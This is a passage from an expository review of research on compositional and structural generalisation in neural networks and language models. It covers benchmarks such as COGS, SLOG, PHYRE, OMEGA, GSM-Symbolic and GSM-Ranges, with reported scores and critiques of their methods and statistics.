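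SLOG also separates depth from length. Its training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, or exactly four, and its test sentences include three levels and five to twelve. The transformer trained from scratch scored zero on three levels when each clause sat in the middle of another, as in "the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased". On deeper nesting, every transformer scored zero when the answer was longer than any in training. When the answer was no longer than that, LLaMA scored 46% on nested phrases and the transformer trained from scratch 29.3%, so length was only part of the problem.

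The AM parser scored 100% on deeper nesting at any length but failed every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" The parser's built-in structure helped with nesting, but this version cannot build trees with crossing links, which these questions require.

Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2024), in *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation*, had models translate English sentences into Japanese instead of logical forms. Their test, SGET, uses training sentences with similar gaps, some of them joined so that no test sentence would be unusually long. A transformer trained from scratch scored 58.2% on lexical cases and 45.2% on structural ones, and Meta's Llama 2 scored 87.0% and 79.4%. Structural cases were still harder, but the difference was far smaller than in COGS.

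The transformer did much better on new structures that kept their English word order in Japanese. It scored 11.9% on subjects with a prepositional phrase, such as "the baby in the room", but 68.4% on subjects with an adjective and 99.5% on extra levels of adjectives ("the unique big square new red bag"). Japanese puts an adjective before its noun, as English does, but it also puts the prepositional phrase before the noun, where English puts it after.

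Llama 2 scored 93.6% on the subjects with a prepositional phrase. Kumon and colleagues warn against reading this as structural generalisation, because its pretraining data may have included such sentences. Moisio and colleagues give the same warning about a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues, in which pretrained models had no trouble with the modifier case of COGS. Prior exposure cannot fully explain these results, because BART and T5 were also pretrained on English and scored zero on the same case. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these scores do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

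### More kinds of phrase in the training data

Moisio and colleagues explain the structural failures differently. COGS has about 400 common nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: plain ones, names, and ones with a prepositional phrase. Hundreds of nouns appear as both subject and object, so a model gets ample evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little that different kinds of noun phrase are.

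They tested this by adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never a prepositional phrase in a subject. Each row below includes the additions from the rows above it. The last column shows accuracy on sentences like "The cake on the table burned".

| Training data | Example of what was added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, enlarged with more sentences of the same kinds | – | 1.7% |
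| Participle phrases in subjects | A dog eating a bone saw a cat. | 6.2% |
| Participle phrases in objects | … saw a cat chasing a mouse. | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% |
| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3% |
| Verb tenses | will walk | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of phrase | dogs a1 a bone | 92.4% |

Enlarging COGS by 60% with familiar kinds of sentence did not help (first row), which rules out the amount of data as the cause. Adding verb tenses is another control, because it increases variety without introducing a new kind of noun phrase. The resulting gain of 4 points is well within the variation between training runs.

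Adding only sentences such as "a dog eating a bone saw a cat", which could teach the model to skip a noun between subject and verb, brought accuracy to just 6.2%. Accuracy rose more as more kinds of phrase appeared in both positions.

A second experiment used SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". Moisio and colleagues built 120 training sets that varied the number of verbs and the number of larger structures separately. With little variety of the relevant kind, accuracy was about 0–3% on both new uses of a word and new uses of a structure. With a lot of variety, accuracy on both rose to between 60% and 90%.

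This is strong evidence that transformers are not inherently bad at structural generalisation, at least for the modifier case, though it does not cover deeper nesting. It also means that the large difference between lexical and structural scores in the original COGS result partly reflects a training set with many words and few structures.

### Lake and Baroni's claim of human-like systematicity

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could achieve human-like systematic generalisation with the right training, and that this answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain the method and retest the network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*.

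Lake and Baroni called the method meta-learning for compositionality. Each training item is a miniature language, with a few worked examples and a question. In one language, "dax", "fep" and "kiki" each stand for a coloured disc. The examples show that "dax blicket" means three discs of dax's colour and "fep blicket" means three discs of fep's, and the network must work out what "kiki blicket" means. The meanings change from item to item and the network's weights stay fixed during the test, so it has to infer the meanings from the examples.

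The test languages have three operations. Here they are in English, with colour names in place of the invented words:

- "blue thrice" gives blue blue blue
- "red surround blue" gives red blue red
- "red after blue" gives blue red

One colour word appears only on its own in the examples, but the question combines it with the operations, which is the same kind of gap as in the hedgehog example. People did the task without special training, and GPT-4 scored 58%. On COGS, according to *Exploring Compositional Generalization*, Lake and Baroni's method scored over 99% on the lexical cases and 0% on the structural ones.

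Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the original worked examples but asked 100 randomly generated questions, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

The paper examines one failure closely. With blue as the held-out colour, for example, the network solved "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice". It answered the second correctly, with blue blue blue red blue red, for 46% of the assignments, or 70% if an alternative reading of the grammar also counts as correct.

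However, the two strings differ more than they seem to, because the answer to the first is six blue discs, which a network can produce without getting any order right. This makes the pair a less clean comparison than Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest, but also makes the original success less impressive. The 25 questions that the network never solved do not depend on this pair.

Other changes that should not matter also affected the network. On the red-and-blue string, its accuracy was 62% when the held-out colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Every operation in training produced two to eight discs, and the network could not learn "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". It could not copy such an answer even when the prompt contained it. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any operation that produced four discs, it could not handle that length reliably.

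Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the order of the worked examples might explain the low accuracy. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy on the red-and-blue string from 46% to 64%, or from 70% to 86% on the more generous count. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard this sensitivity to order as a further failure of systematicity. They did not test people on the new questions, and they concede that people might fail too, though they doubt it.

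Their other objection would hold even if the network had made no mistakes. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked in 1988 why any mind that understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system could handle a small language perfectly by looking up each sentence in a list of meanings, but that would not explain why the list is complete. On this reading, no accuracy score can answer their question, and the network's mistakes count only against the narrower claim that it behaves systematically.

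## Models trained on puzzles, physical scenes and mathematics with chosen gaps

Researchers have also left deliberate gaps in training data made of physics puzzles, number grids and mathematics problems. The gap in COGS, which uses sentences, was a familiar word or phrase in a new place, but in these studies it can be a whole rule or method of solution.

### PHYRE

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) is a set of physics puzzles in a simulated two-dimensional world with gravity, friction and collisions. The goal is to make two objects, such as a green ball and a blue wall, touch for at least three seconds. The player acts only once, choosing the position and size of a new ball before the simulation runs. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player can try again. In a harder tier, the player places two balls.

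Each tier has 25 templates, and each template generates 100 puzzles that share a goal but start with the objects in different places. In the within-template test, an agent trains on some of a template's puzzles and is tested on the rest, which is a value change. The cross-template test is a structure change that rearranges known mechanisms. Its test puzzles all come from templates missing from the training data. The laws of physics stay the same, but different objects affect one another, and the solution may need a different trick.

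The score rewards solving puzzles in few attempts:

- score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀)

Here sₖ is the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts, and the weight wₖ is log(k + 1) − log(k), which shrinks as k grows. An agent that solved every puzzle on its first attempt would score 100, and one that always needed ten attempts would score 50.

The main agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), learned from 100,000 random placements per training puzzle to predict whether a placement would work. In the test, it ranked 10,000 placements and tried the most promising first. The last row of the table comes from *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of later work.

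| Agent | One ball, familiar templates | One ball, new templates | Two balls, familiar templates | Two balls, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| DQN that keeps learning during the test | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |
| Best later method, to 2023 | 86 | 56 | 77 | 24 |

Random placement scored about the same on familiar and new templates, so the new templates did not have noticeably fewer winning placements. This rules out one simple reason they might have been harder.

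The DQN that kept learning attempted each test puzzle up to 100 times and trained on the results. By the time it reached a later puzzle, it might have practised on others from the same template, so its higher score is weaker evidence of generalisation.

Later methods improved on the ordinary DQN in both one-ball tests. Only one later study in the survey covered the two-ball tier, and its method gained 9 points on familiar templates and 1 point on new ones.

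An agent could fail on a new template because it mispredicts how the objects will move, or because it chooses badly despite good predictions. *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* (2022) reports that agents given the exact motion did far better than agents that judged a placement directly, but that agents that had to predict the motion lost this advantage.

*Causal-PIK* (Parés-Morlans, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that treats two placements as similar if it predicts that they will move the objects in similar ways. One failed attempt then counts against all similar placements. On one-ball templates it had not seen in training, the system's prediction error was more than five times as large as when the researchers trained the predictor on those templates. Yet that training raised the system's score only from 41.6 to 45. The system also checks its highest-ranked placements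 in a noisy simulator, which may compensate for poor predictions. The two studies are compatible if predictions help a lot only when they are nearly exact, which might be the case if small errors grow with each collision.

### Phy-Q and unfamiliar games

A new PHYRE template may require a trick that no training template contains. Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) argue in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* that an agent may then fail because the split between training and test templates is unfair, not because it reasons poorly. They wrote 75 templates for the game Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The templates fall into 15 groups, and all the templates in a group can be solved with the same general rule, such as rolling a round object along a surface into the target. Agents trained on some templates from a group and were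 tested on others from the same group.

Four learning agents passed about 24–33% of levels on familiar templates but only 9–14% on new ones, even though training had covered the rule. Three hand-written programs from an Angry Birds competition passed 14–15% of levels on the familiar templates and nearly twice as many as the learning agents on the new ones. The new templates were therefore not harder for programs that already contained general rules.

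Moving to a different game is a bigger change. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) adapted six physics games for vision-language models, which take both images and text. *ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) then used reinforcement learning to train such models on two of the games and tested them on the other four. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by a model with 3 billion parameters.

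| Game | Random actions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE (used in training) | 10.8% | 5.9% | 34.5% |
| I-PHYRE (used in training) | 53.3% | 16.7% | 60.0% |
| Kinetix | 21.4% | 16.2% | 19.2% |
| Pooltool (billiards) | 48.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Angry Birds | 17.7% | 17.7% | 29.4% |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4% | 8.0% | 12.1% |

The model improved by 29 and 43 points on the two games it trained on and by 3 to 12 points on the others. On Kinetix and Cut the Rope it ended up close to random play. The 12-point gain was on Angry Birds, which has only 34 levels in this suite, so the model went from solving 6 levels to solving 10.

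Xu and colleagues conclude that their method teaches models the physics of unfamiliar games. They note that their full system solved 71% of the billiards puzzles, more than double the 26% solved by OpenAI's o3. But random shots solved 48%, so the comparison with o3 makes the result look stronger than it is. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 68% without any of this training.

### Small worlds with 49 extra rules

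Physics puzzles make it hard to say exactly which rule is new. Gangloff and Hůla avoided this problem with their grid puzzles, because they wrote every rule themselves. Each puzzle is a 6×6 grid in which every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6 once. Two to four extra rules also apply, from a pool of 49:

- 11 forbid repeated numbers in a region, such as a box or a diagonal.
- 2 forbid equal numbers in cells that are a knight's move or a diagonal step apart.
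- 4 restrict a diagonal to odd or to even numbers.
- 32 link rows or columns. For example, each number in row 6 might have to equal the number in the same column of row 1 plus 3, counting on from 6 to 1. A 5 in row 1 then requires a 2 in row 6.

A set of extra rules defines a world. The researchers generated 500 training worlds with 2,000 puzzles each. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and an answer counts as correct only if all 36 cells are right.

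The experiment used three versions of a network with about a million parameters, each trained on different inputs. The first received only the puzzle. The second also received a description of the extra rules, with four slots per rule for its type, direction, position and number (such as "link, row, 1 and 6, 3"). The third received two solved grids from the same world and had to infer the rules from them. The puzzle-only version is a useful baseline because the numbers already in a puzzle give clues about its rules.

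| What is new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| The combination of rules, such as A, B and D after training on ABC, AD and BD | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| A pair of rules that never occurred together in training | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| A rule, though every pair of its components occurred in training | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
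| A rule with a pair of components that never occurred together in training | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

The first row is a value change and the others are structure changes. New combinations of rules barely lowered accuracy, so structure changes are not always hard for a network. When two rules had never appeared together in training, accuracy with the description was 31 points lower than on new combinations. The baseline was only 2 points lower, so harder puzzles cannot explain the difference.

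The description's small lead over solved grids on new combinations depends on the length of training. After a shorter schedule, the network given descriptions scored 94.5% and the one given solved grids scored 75.7%. The choice of training worlds can matter even more. An earlier version of the study reported 66% for descriptions on new combinations. Running the old training code on the new worlds gave 95.0%, and running the new code on the old worlds gave 66.5%, so the choice of worlds had caused the low score.

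### Connected support

Training data have connected support if a chain of training worlds links any two rules. If rule A occurs with rule B in one world and B with C in another, then A and C are linked even if they never occur together. Gangloff and Hůla take this condition from a 2024 paper by Schug and colleagues, who found that networks need it to learn separate rules that they can recombine freely.

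For the test of new pairs, Gangloff and Hůla broke the chain by putting the linking rules in one group and all other rules in another, with no training world containing rules from both. They then replaced some training worlds with worlds that mixed the groups, and kept the test the same.

| Mixed worlds, out of 500 | Tested pairs that occurred in training | Description | Two solved grids |
|---|---|---|---|
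| 0 | 0% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 70.0% | 88.6% |
| 25 | 34% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| 100 | 64% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| 373 | 86% | 98.5% | 97.0% |

A single mixed world is enough to connect the two groups, since the rules within each group were already linked. But the network given descriptions had barely improved with five mixed worlds, so connected support was not enough by itself. With 25 mixed worlds, accuracy reached 89%, even though two-thirds of the tested pairs were still new. This resembles the result on COGS, where having more kinds of noun phrase in the training data helped a transformer with a kind it had never seen in the tested position.

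The researchers ran a similar experiment on new rules. They held out five rules that link columns and varied how many training worlds contained any of the other ten. With no such worlds, the network was trained on links between rows and on a different kind of rule about columns, but never on a link between columns, and its accuracy with the description was 34.6%. Accuracy rose to only 48.0% with 25 such worlds, even though these included all ten of the other column links, and to 79.0% with 100.

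### Why a correct description can hurt

When the components of a new rule had never occurred together in training, the network given a description did worse than the one given no information. The same happened in six more versions of the experiment, which held out other rules or used newly drawn worlds. In those versions, the network given a description scored 9 to 17 points below the one given no information. In one of them, doubling the length of training did not help, but doubling the number of training worlds narrowed the gap to 4 points.

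Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the network comes to rely on the description. If it always receives a correct description, it does not need to learn to infer rules from the numbers in the grid. When the description contains an unfamiliar pair of components, the network cannot use it properly and has no other method. The baseline network had to learn to infer the rules from the start.

Two further tests support this explanation. First, the researchers removed the description at test time. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar rules fell from 98.3% to 37.4%, about half the baseline of 75.4%, so the network had learned little about inferring rules. Second, they trained a new network with the description blanked out in half of the training examples. It scored 58.8% on the new column links, above the baseline for that test, and lost only 2 points on new combinations. The scores support the crutch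 explanation well, but the researchers did not examine the inside of the networks to observe the mechanism directly.

The description should make the formulation step of a solution easier, since it states which rule applies. But the experiment shows that a network can fail to turn a correct statement of a rule into the right operations. Solved grids worked better on the new rules, perhaps because they show the rule's effect on the numbers, so the network does not have to decode an unfamiliar combination of symbols.

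### From small networks to large models

Gangloff and Hůla did not test large language models, and there are reasons to doubt that the same failure would occur in them. Their network reads a code of 36 symbols and cannot write out its reasoning. Words such as "column" and "add" appear together in many of the texts used to train a large model, so a pair of ordinary concepts is rarely new to it. Their network also seems to have learned to rely on the complete list of rules attached to every problem, and ordinary text does not attach such a list to every problem.

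Small networks are better suited than large models to finding causes. A researcher can keep the test fixed, change 25 of 500 training worlds, and attribute the change in accuracy to those 25 worlds. Doing the same with a large model would require an expensive new training run for each version of the data. The small experiment suggests that success with a stated rule depends on how often its components occurred together in training, a hypothesis researchers can then check in larger models.

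As with COGS, though, the scores themselves are a poor guide to how often a large model will fail. The scores of small networks trained on records of chess or Othello games are also a poor guide to this.

### OMEGA and new mathematical methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, studied a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train it on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on three kinds of new problem:

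- Exploratory problems need the same method on a more complex case. The model might train on counting rectangles inside an octagon and then face a twelve-sided figure.
- Compositional problems combine two skills that the model practised separately. One example is finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, after practice with the divisors of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials.
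- Transformative problems look familiar, but the practised method fails or takes far too long.

A pair of counting problems illustrates the last kind. The training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. A solver can add up the cases: 40 words have three c's, 60 have two and 30 have one, for a total of 130. The test problem asks how many words of length n can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Listing cases no longer works, because n could be any number. A solver can instead count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of the same letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3. Only the quantities of letters and the word length differ between the two problems, but as with the courier's depot, this change in values requires a new formulation.

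Training helped most with exploratory problems, though the gains varied widely. On logic puzzles, where the model started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points at the levels of complexity used in training and by 53 points at a higher level. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisors, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

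Accuracy on compositional problems improved much less. The model often scored above 69% on the separate skills after training, but its accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by only a few points, and not at all for the polynomial example. Accuracy should be somewhat lower on combined problems, because the model can fail at either skill. A model that succeeds at each of two skills 70% of the time, independently, would solve only 49% of problems that need both. But if combining skills added no further difficulty, large gains on the separate skills should still have produced clear gains on the combined problems.

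In the two most successful pairings, accuracy on the combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one of the practised skills with a related one, most of the gain disappeared. This suggests that practising the right skills helped, but only a little.

On transformative problems, accuracy usually stayed near zero. Accuracy on one type rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method and succeeded only on simple cases where that method happened to work. These problems may be too hard for a model of this size, and it was trained on only 1,000 problems. The result does not rule out that reinforcement learning on a larger scale could produce new methods.

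The model may also have learned some of the missing methods before this training, which may explain its results on problems about the rank of a matrix (the number of its rows that are independent of one another). Before the extra training, the model solved 70% of the transformative rank problems. Training raised its accuracy on the ordinary rank problems by 56 points but lowered its accuracy on the transformative ones by 30. Practising the usual method had made the model worse at problems that needed a different one. Difficulty cannot explain the fall, because the problems were of the same type before and after.

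## Existing models given familiar problems with new numbers

Testers cannot leave gaps in the training data of a finished commercial model, but they can take a problem it has probably seen and give it new numbers. These problems usually come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions. However, the questions had been public since 2021, so the models might have memorised some of the answers.

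### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Each template states which names and numbers can vary and what conditions the numbers must meet, such as dividing evenly so that the answer is a whole number. This produced 50 tests of 100 questions each, which differ only in names and numbers. The researchers gave the tests to 25 models, with eight solved examples in every prompt.

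New names alone changed the scores little. New numbers lowered them more, and new names and numbers together lowered them most. Most models did better on the 100 original questions than on the new versions, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data. Scores also varied from test to test, with Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores across 50 tests more than 12 points apart.

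Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the structure of problems by adding clauses. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. One added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces it to $18.

A final set of problems adds an irrelevant clause. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

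| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 19% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82% | 65% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79% | 68% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 94% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably cannot reason logically and instead reproduce solution steps from their training data. The value changes provide little support for this conclusion, since the drops in score are modest in the small models and close to zero in GPT-4o. Adding clauses lowered scores much more. The added clauses make the old method fail, as do the edits in MATH-Perturb, a later and harder benchmark, but they also require more calculation. The phone bill problem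 takes four operations in the original and seven with one more clause. Even in 2024, o1-preview handled both extra clauses.

The irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy, but some of these questions can be read another way. One question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but o1-preview compared the cost of what was left. School problems rarely include useless facts, so a solver has some reason to use every number. This explanation is weaker for another test, in which the prompt contained eight solved questions, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

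### A re-evaluation with mixed-effects models

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the 25 models, all with downloadable weights and at most 27 billion parameters. They checked whether each model's drop was larger than chance would explain.

The 5,000 new questions contain less information than their number suggests. A model that understands discounts will tend to solve all 50 versions of a question about a discount, and one that doesn't will tend to fail all 50. Treating the answers as 5,000 independent results would exaggerate the certainty of any conclusion. A mixed-effects model avoids this by giving each question its own level of difficulty:

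- log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × new + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The variable "new" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The random effect u has one value for each of the 100 questions, shared by the original and its 50 versions. These values are assumed to follow a bell curve around zero. Because u accounts for the differences between questions, b measures how much the new names and numbers change the odds.

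To estimate the uncertainty in b, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the equation again. They did this 2,000 times for each model. If b has the same sign in nearly all the fits, the change is statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions.

Only 8 of the 20 models' scores changed significantly, all for the worse. Testing 20 models at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false alarm. After a correction for this, only the fall in Microsoft's phi-2 score, from 60% to 40%, remained significant.

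The other models may still have done worse on the new versions. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change was a loss of 5 points. With only 100 original questions, a drop of that size is hard to establish for any single model. Every model also answered the same questions, so the 19 falls are not independent evidence. If the original questions happened to have easier numbers than the new versions, every model's score would tend to fall.

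The repeat also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original study, where Gemma 7B fell from 50% to 25.6%. Długosz and colleagues measured 48% and 47.7% for the same model. The original table lists the same 25.6% for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B, so the figure may be a copying error.

### Larger numbers and prompts that ask for code

The new versions did contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened the ranges slightly to get enough versions of each question, and judged the effect too small to matter. Długosz and colleagues compared the proportion of numbers below each possible size in the two sets and found differences of up to 12 percentage points.

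They then gave each question a score for its numbers by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text. A question about a parcel of 30 kg and 120 litres would score 1.5 + 2.1 = 3.6. When they added this score to the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions. The model got 98.9% of calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would account for about 2 of the 8 points that the model lost. On questions with two added clauses, 97.1% of the calculations were still correct, so arithmetic errors cannot explain a score of 42%.

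Długosz and colleagues looked for the cause in each of the eight models by rewriting the solved examples in the prompt. Some examples were Python functions, and the researchers ran the functions that the models wrote in reply, so the models had to formulate the problem and bind the numbers but not do the arithmetic. Other examples listed what each number stood for under the heading "Given" before using it, which should help with binding.

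The results differed between models:

- phi-2 lost 20 points on the new versions with the original prompt. With the two kinds of code prompt it gained 4 points or lost 2, and neither change was significant. Its accuracy on the new versions rose from 40% to at least 64%, so its main weakness was probably execution.
- Gemma 2B lost 10 points with plainly reworded examples but gained 2.5 with the "Given" list. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it has trouble with binding. The evidence is thin, because the list lowered its score on the originals from 21% to 12% and raised its score on the new versions only from 11% to 14.5%.
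- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B lost significantly only with the original prompt, and large numbers did not explain the loss. This fits the idea that they reproduce learned patterns.
- Llama 3 8B struggled with the rewording itself. Its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21%, and many of its answers were empty.

Długosz and colleagues treat these diagnoses as hypotheses because they observed only the models' answers. They also left out the proprietary models and any models released after the original study, so their results do not describe current leading models.

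### The dispute over significance tests

Mirzadeh and colleagues had already faced a similar critique from Ivanova and colleagues in 2025. They accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions and doubt that extensive testing adds much. In their view, anyone who understands a question should solve every version of it. They give the example of a pupil who always solves primary-school problems and never solves secondary-school ones, and who would therefore score exactly 50% on every even mixture of the two. By this reasoning, a model whose score varies when only the names change has not understood the questions, whether or not its average falls.

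Part of this objection does not apply to the mixed-effects analysis. Mirzadeh and colleagues criticised the assumption that a model has the same chance of success on every question. The mixed-effects analysis does not make that assumption, because its random effect allows the chance of success to range from almost zero on some questions to almost certain on others.

The analysis measures only the average change. If a model gained as much on some questions as it lost on others, its average would not change, even though its answers depended on irrelevant details. Mirzadeh and colleagues are therefore right that variation matters separately from the average. But the variation does not show that the models are not reasoning, because occasional slips in reading or arithmetic would also produce it. The variation is also not unusually large. A solver with a 79% chance of answering each question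 correctly would have a standard deviation of about 4 points across tests of 100 questions, and Gemma 2 9B's was 3 points.

### GSM-Ranges

If large numbers lower a model's score, the model may be choosing the wrong operations or getting the sums wrong. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built GSM-Ranges to tell these apart. They took 100 GSM8K questions with one- and two-digit numbers and no division, and replaced the numbers at six levels:

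1. Numbers with as many digits as the originals
2. 100 to 1,000
3. 1,000 to 10,000
4. 10,000 to 100,000
5. 100,000 to 1 million
6. 1 million to 10 million

Each level has 50 versions of every question. In one original, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class who pay $15 each. At level 6, she teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday. To keep the arithmetic manageable, the researchers enlarged only one number in each multiplication, so each class has only 25 students, who pay $35 each.

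When a model's answer was wrong, the researchers had GPT-4o translate the written solution into Python, keeping any mistakes in the reasoning, and then ran the code. If the code gave the correct answer, the model had reasoned correctly but made a mistake in arithmetic or in copying a number. Otherwise, they counted a logical error. They gave GPT-4o the numbers from the question but not the question itself, because it tended to repair faulty reasoning when it had the full question. A manual check of 200 classifications found 197 correct.

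The table shows the percentage of all answers with each kind of error. Answers with both kinds count as logical errors.

| Model | Logical, originals | Logical, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Other, level 1 | Other, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| WizardMath 7B | 7 | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 29 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
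| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Arithmetic and copying errors rose most, as one would expect. But logical errors also rose, by 14 points in Gemma 2 2B, even though the correct method was the same at every level. Grading mistakes by GPT-4o cannot account for this increase. If it misjudged 1.5% of Gemma's wrong answers at level 6, the rate found in the manual check, the effect would be about one point.

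GPT-4o's logical errors hardly rose between levels 1 and 6, although they reached 6.9% at levels 2 and 3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was equally steady, though it answered only 100 questions per level. It wrote an average of 288 tokens (words or pieces of words) at level 1 and 580 at level 6, partly because the numbers were longer.

In most of the other models, logical errors rose faster between levels 1 and 3 than between levels 3 and 6. Shrestha and colleagues point out that 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000. If the models' training data are similar, numbers in the thousands may already be so rare that larger ones are only slightly less familiar.

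### How new values can disturb formulation

New numbers leave the formulation unchanged in the five-step account of a solution, but a language model may not separate the steps. It writes its solution one token at a time, and each token depends on all the preceding text, including the digits, so unfamiliar digits can change which operation the model writes next.

Shrestha and colleagues give examples of logical errors that were rare or absent at level 1. In one, Finn sees 9,360,266 tadpoles, 7,180,820 more come out of hiding, and then 12,947,038 hide under a rock. The model added the last number instead of subtracting it, which is an error of formulation. In another, Joan is 2,112,084 years older than Jessa, and the model took this difference to be Joan's age. This is an error of binding, so the "logical" category includes errors at more than one step.

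The models could usually still produce the correct method when sampled repeatedly. Shrestha and colleagues randomly sampled up to 48 answers to each question from four of the smaller models. With one sample, Gemma 2 2B's solution had the correct logic on 74% of level 1 questions and 59% of level 6 questions. With 48 samples, at least one solution had the correct logic on 92% of level 1 questions and 94% of level 6 questions. The other three models' scores on the two levels also ended up within 2 percentage points of each other.

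Large numbers thus seem to make the correct formulation less likely, but not impossible. However, 48 attempts is a lenient test, because a model that reasons correctly only 5% of the time has a 91% chance of doing so at least once if the attempts are independent. Studies of a model's internals can better show how the numbers interfere.

Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Their dataset, GSM-ALT, has 250 templates, each with 1,000 versions using numbers from 1 to 99 and 1,000 using numbers up to 9,999. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of six models, scored 97% on the original problems, 89% on the versions with smaller numbers and 52% on those with larger ones.

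Another language model rewrote each solution as algebra, to separate errors in calculation from errors in reasoning. This averages the results over the six models:

| Numbers | Calculation errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3% | 10% |
| 1 to 99 | 18% | 14% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 45% | 19% |

The rewriting succeeded only about 90% of the time, so the exact division between the two columns is uncertain.

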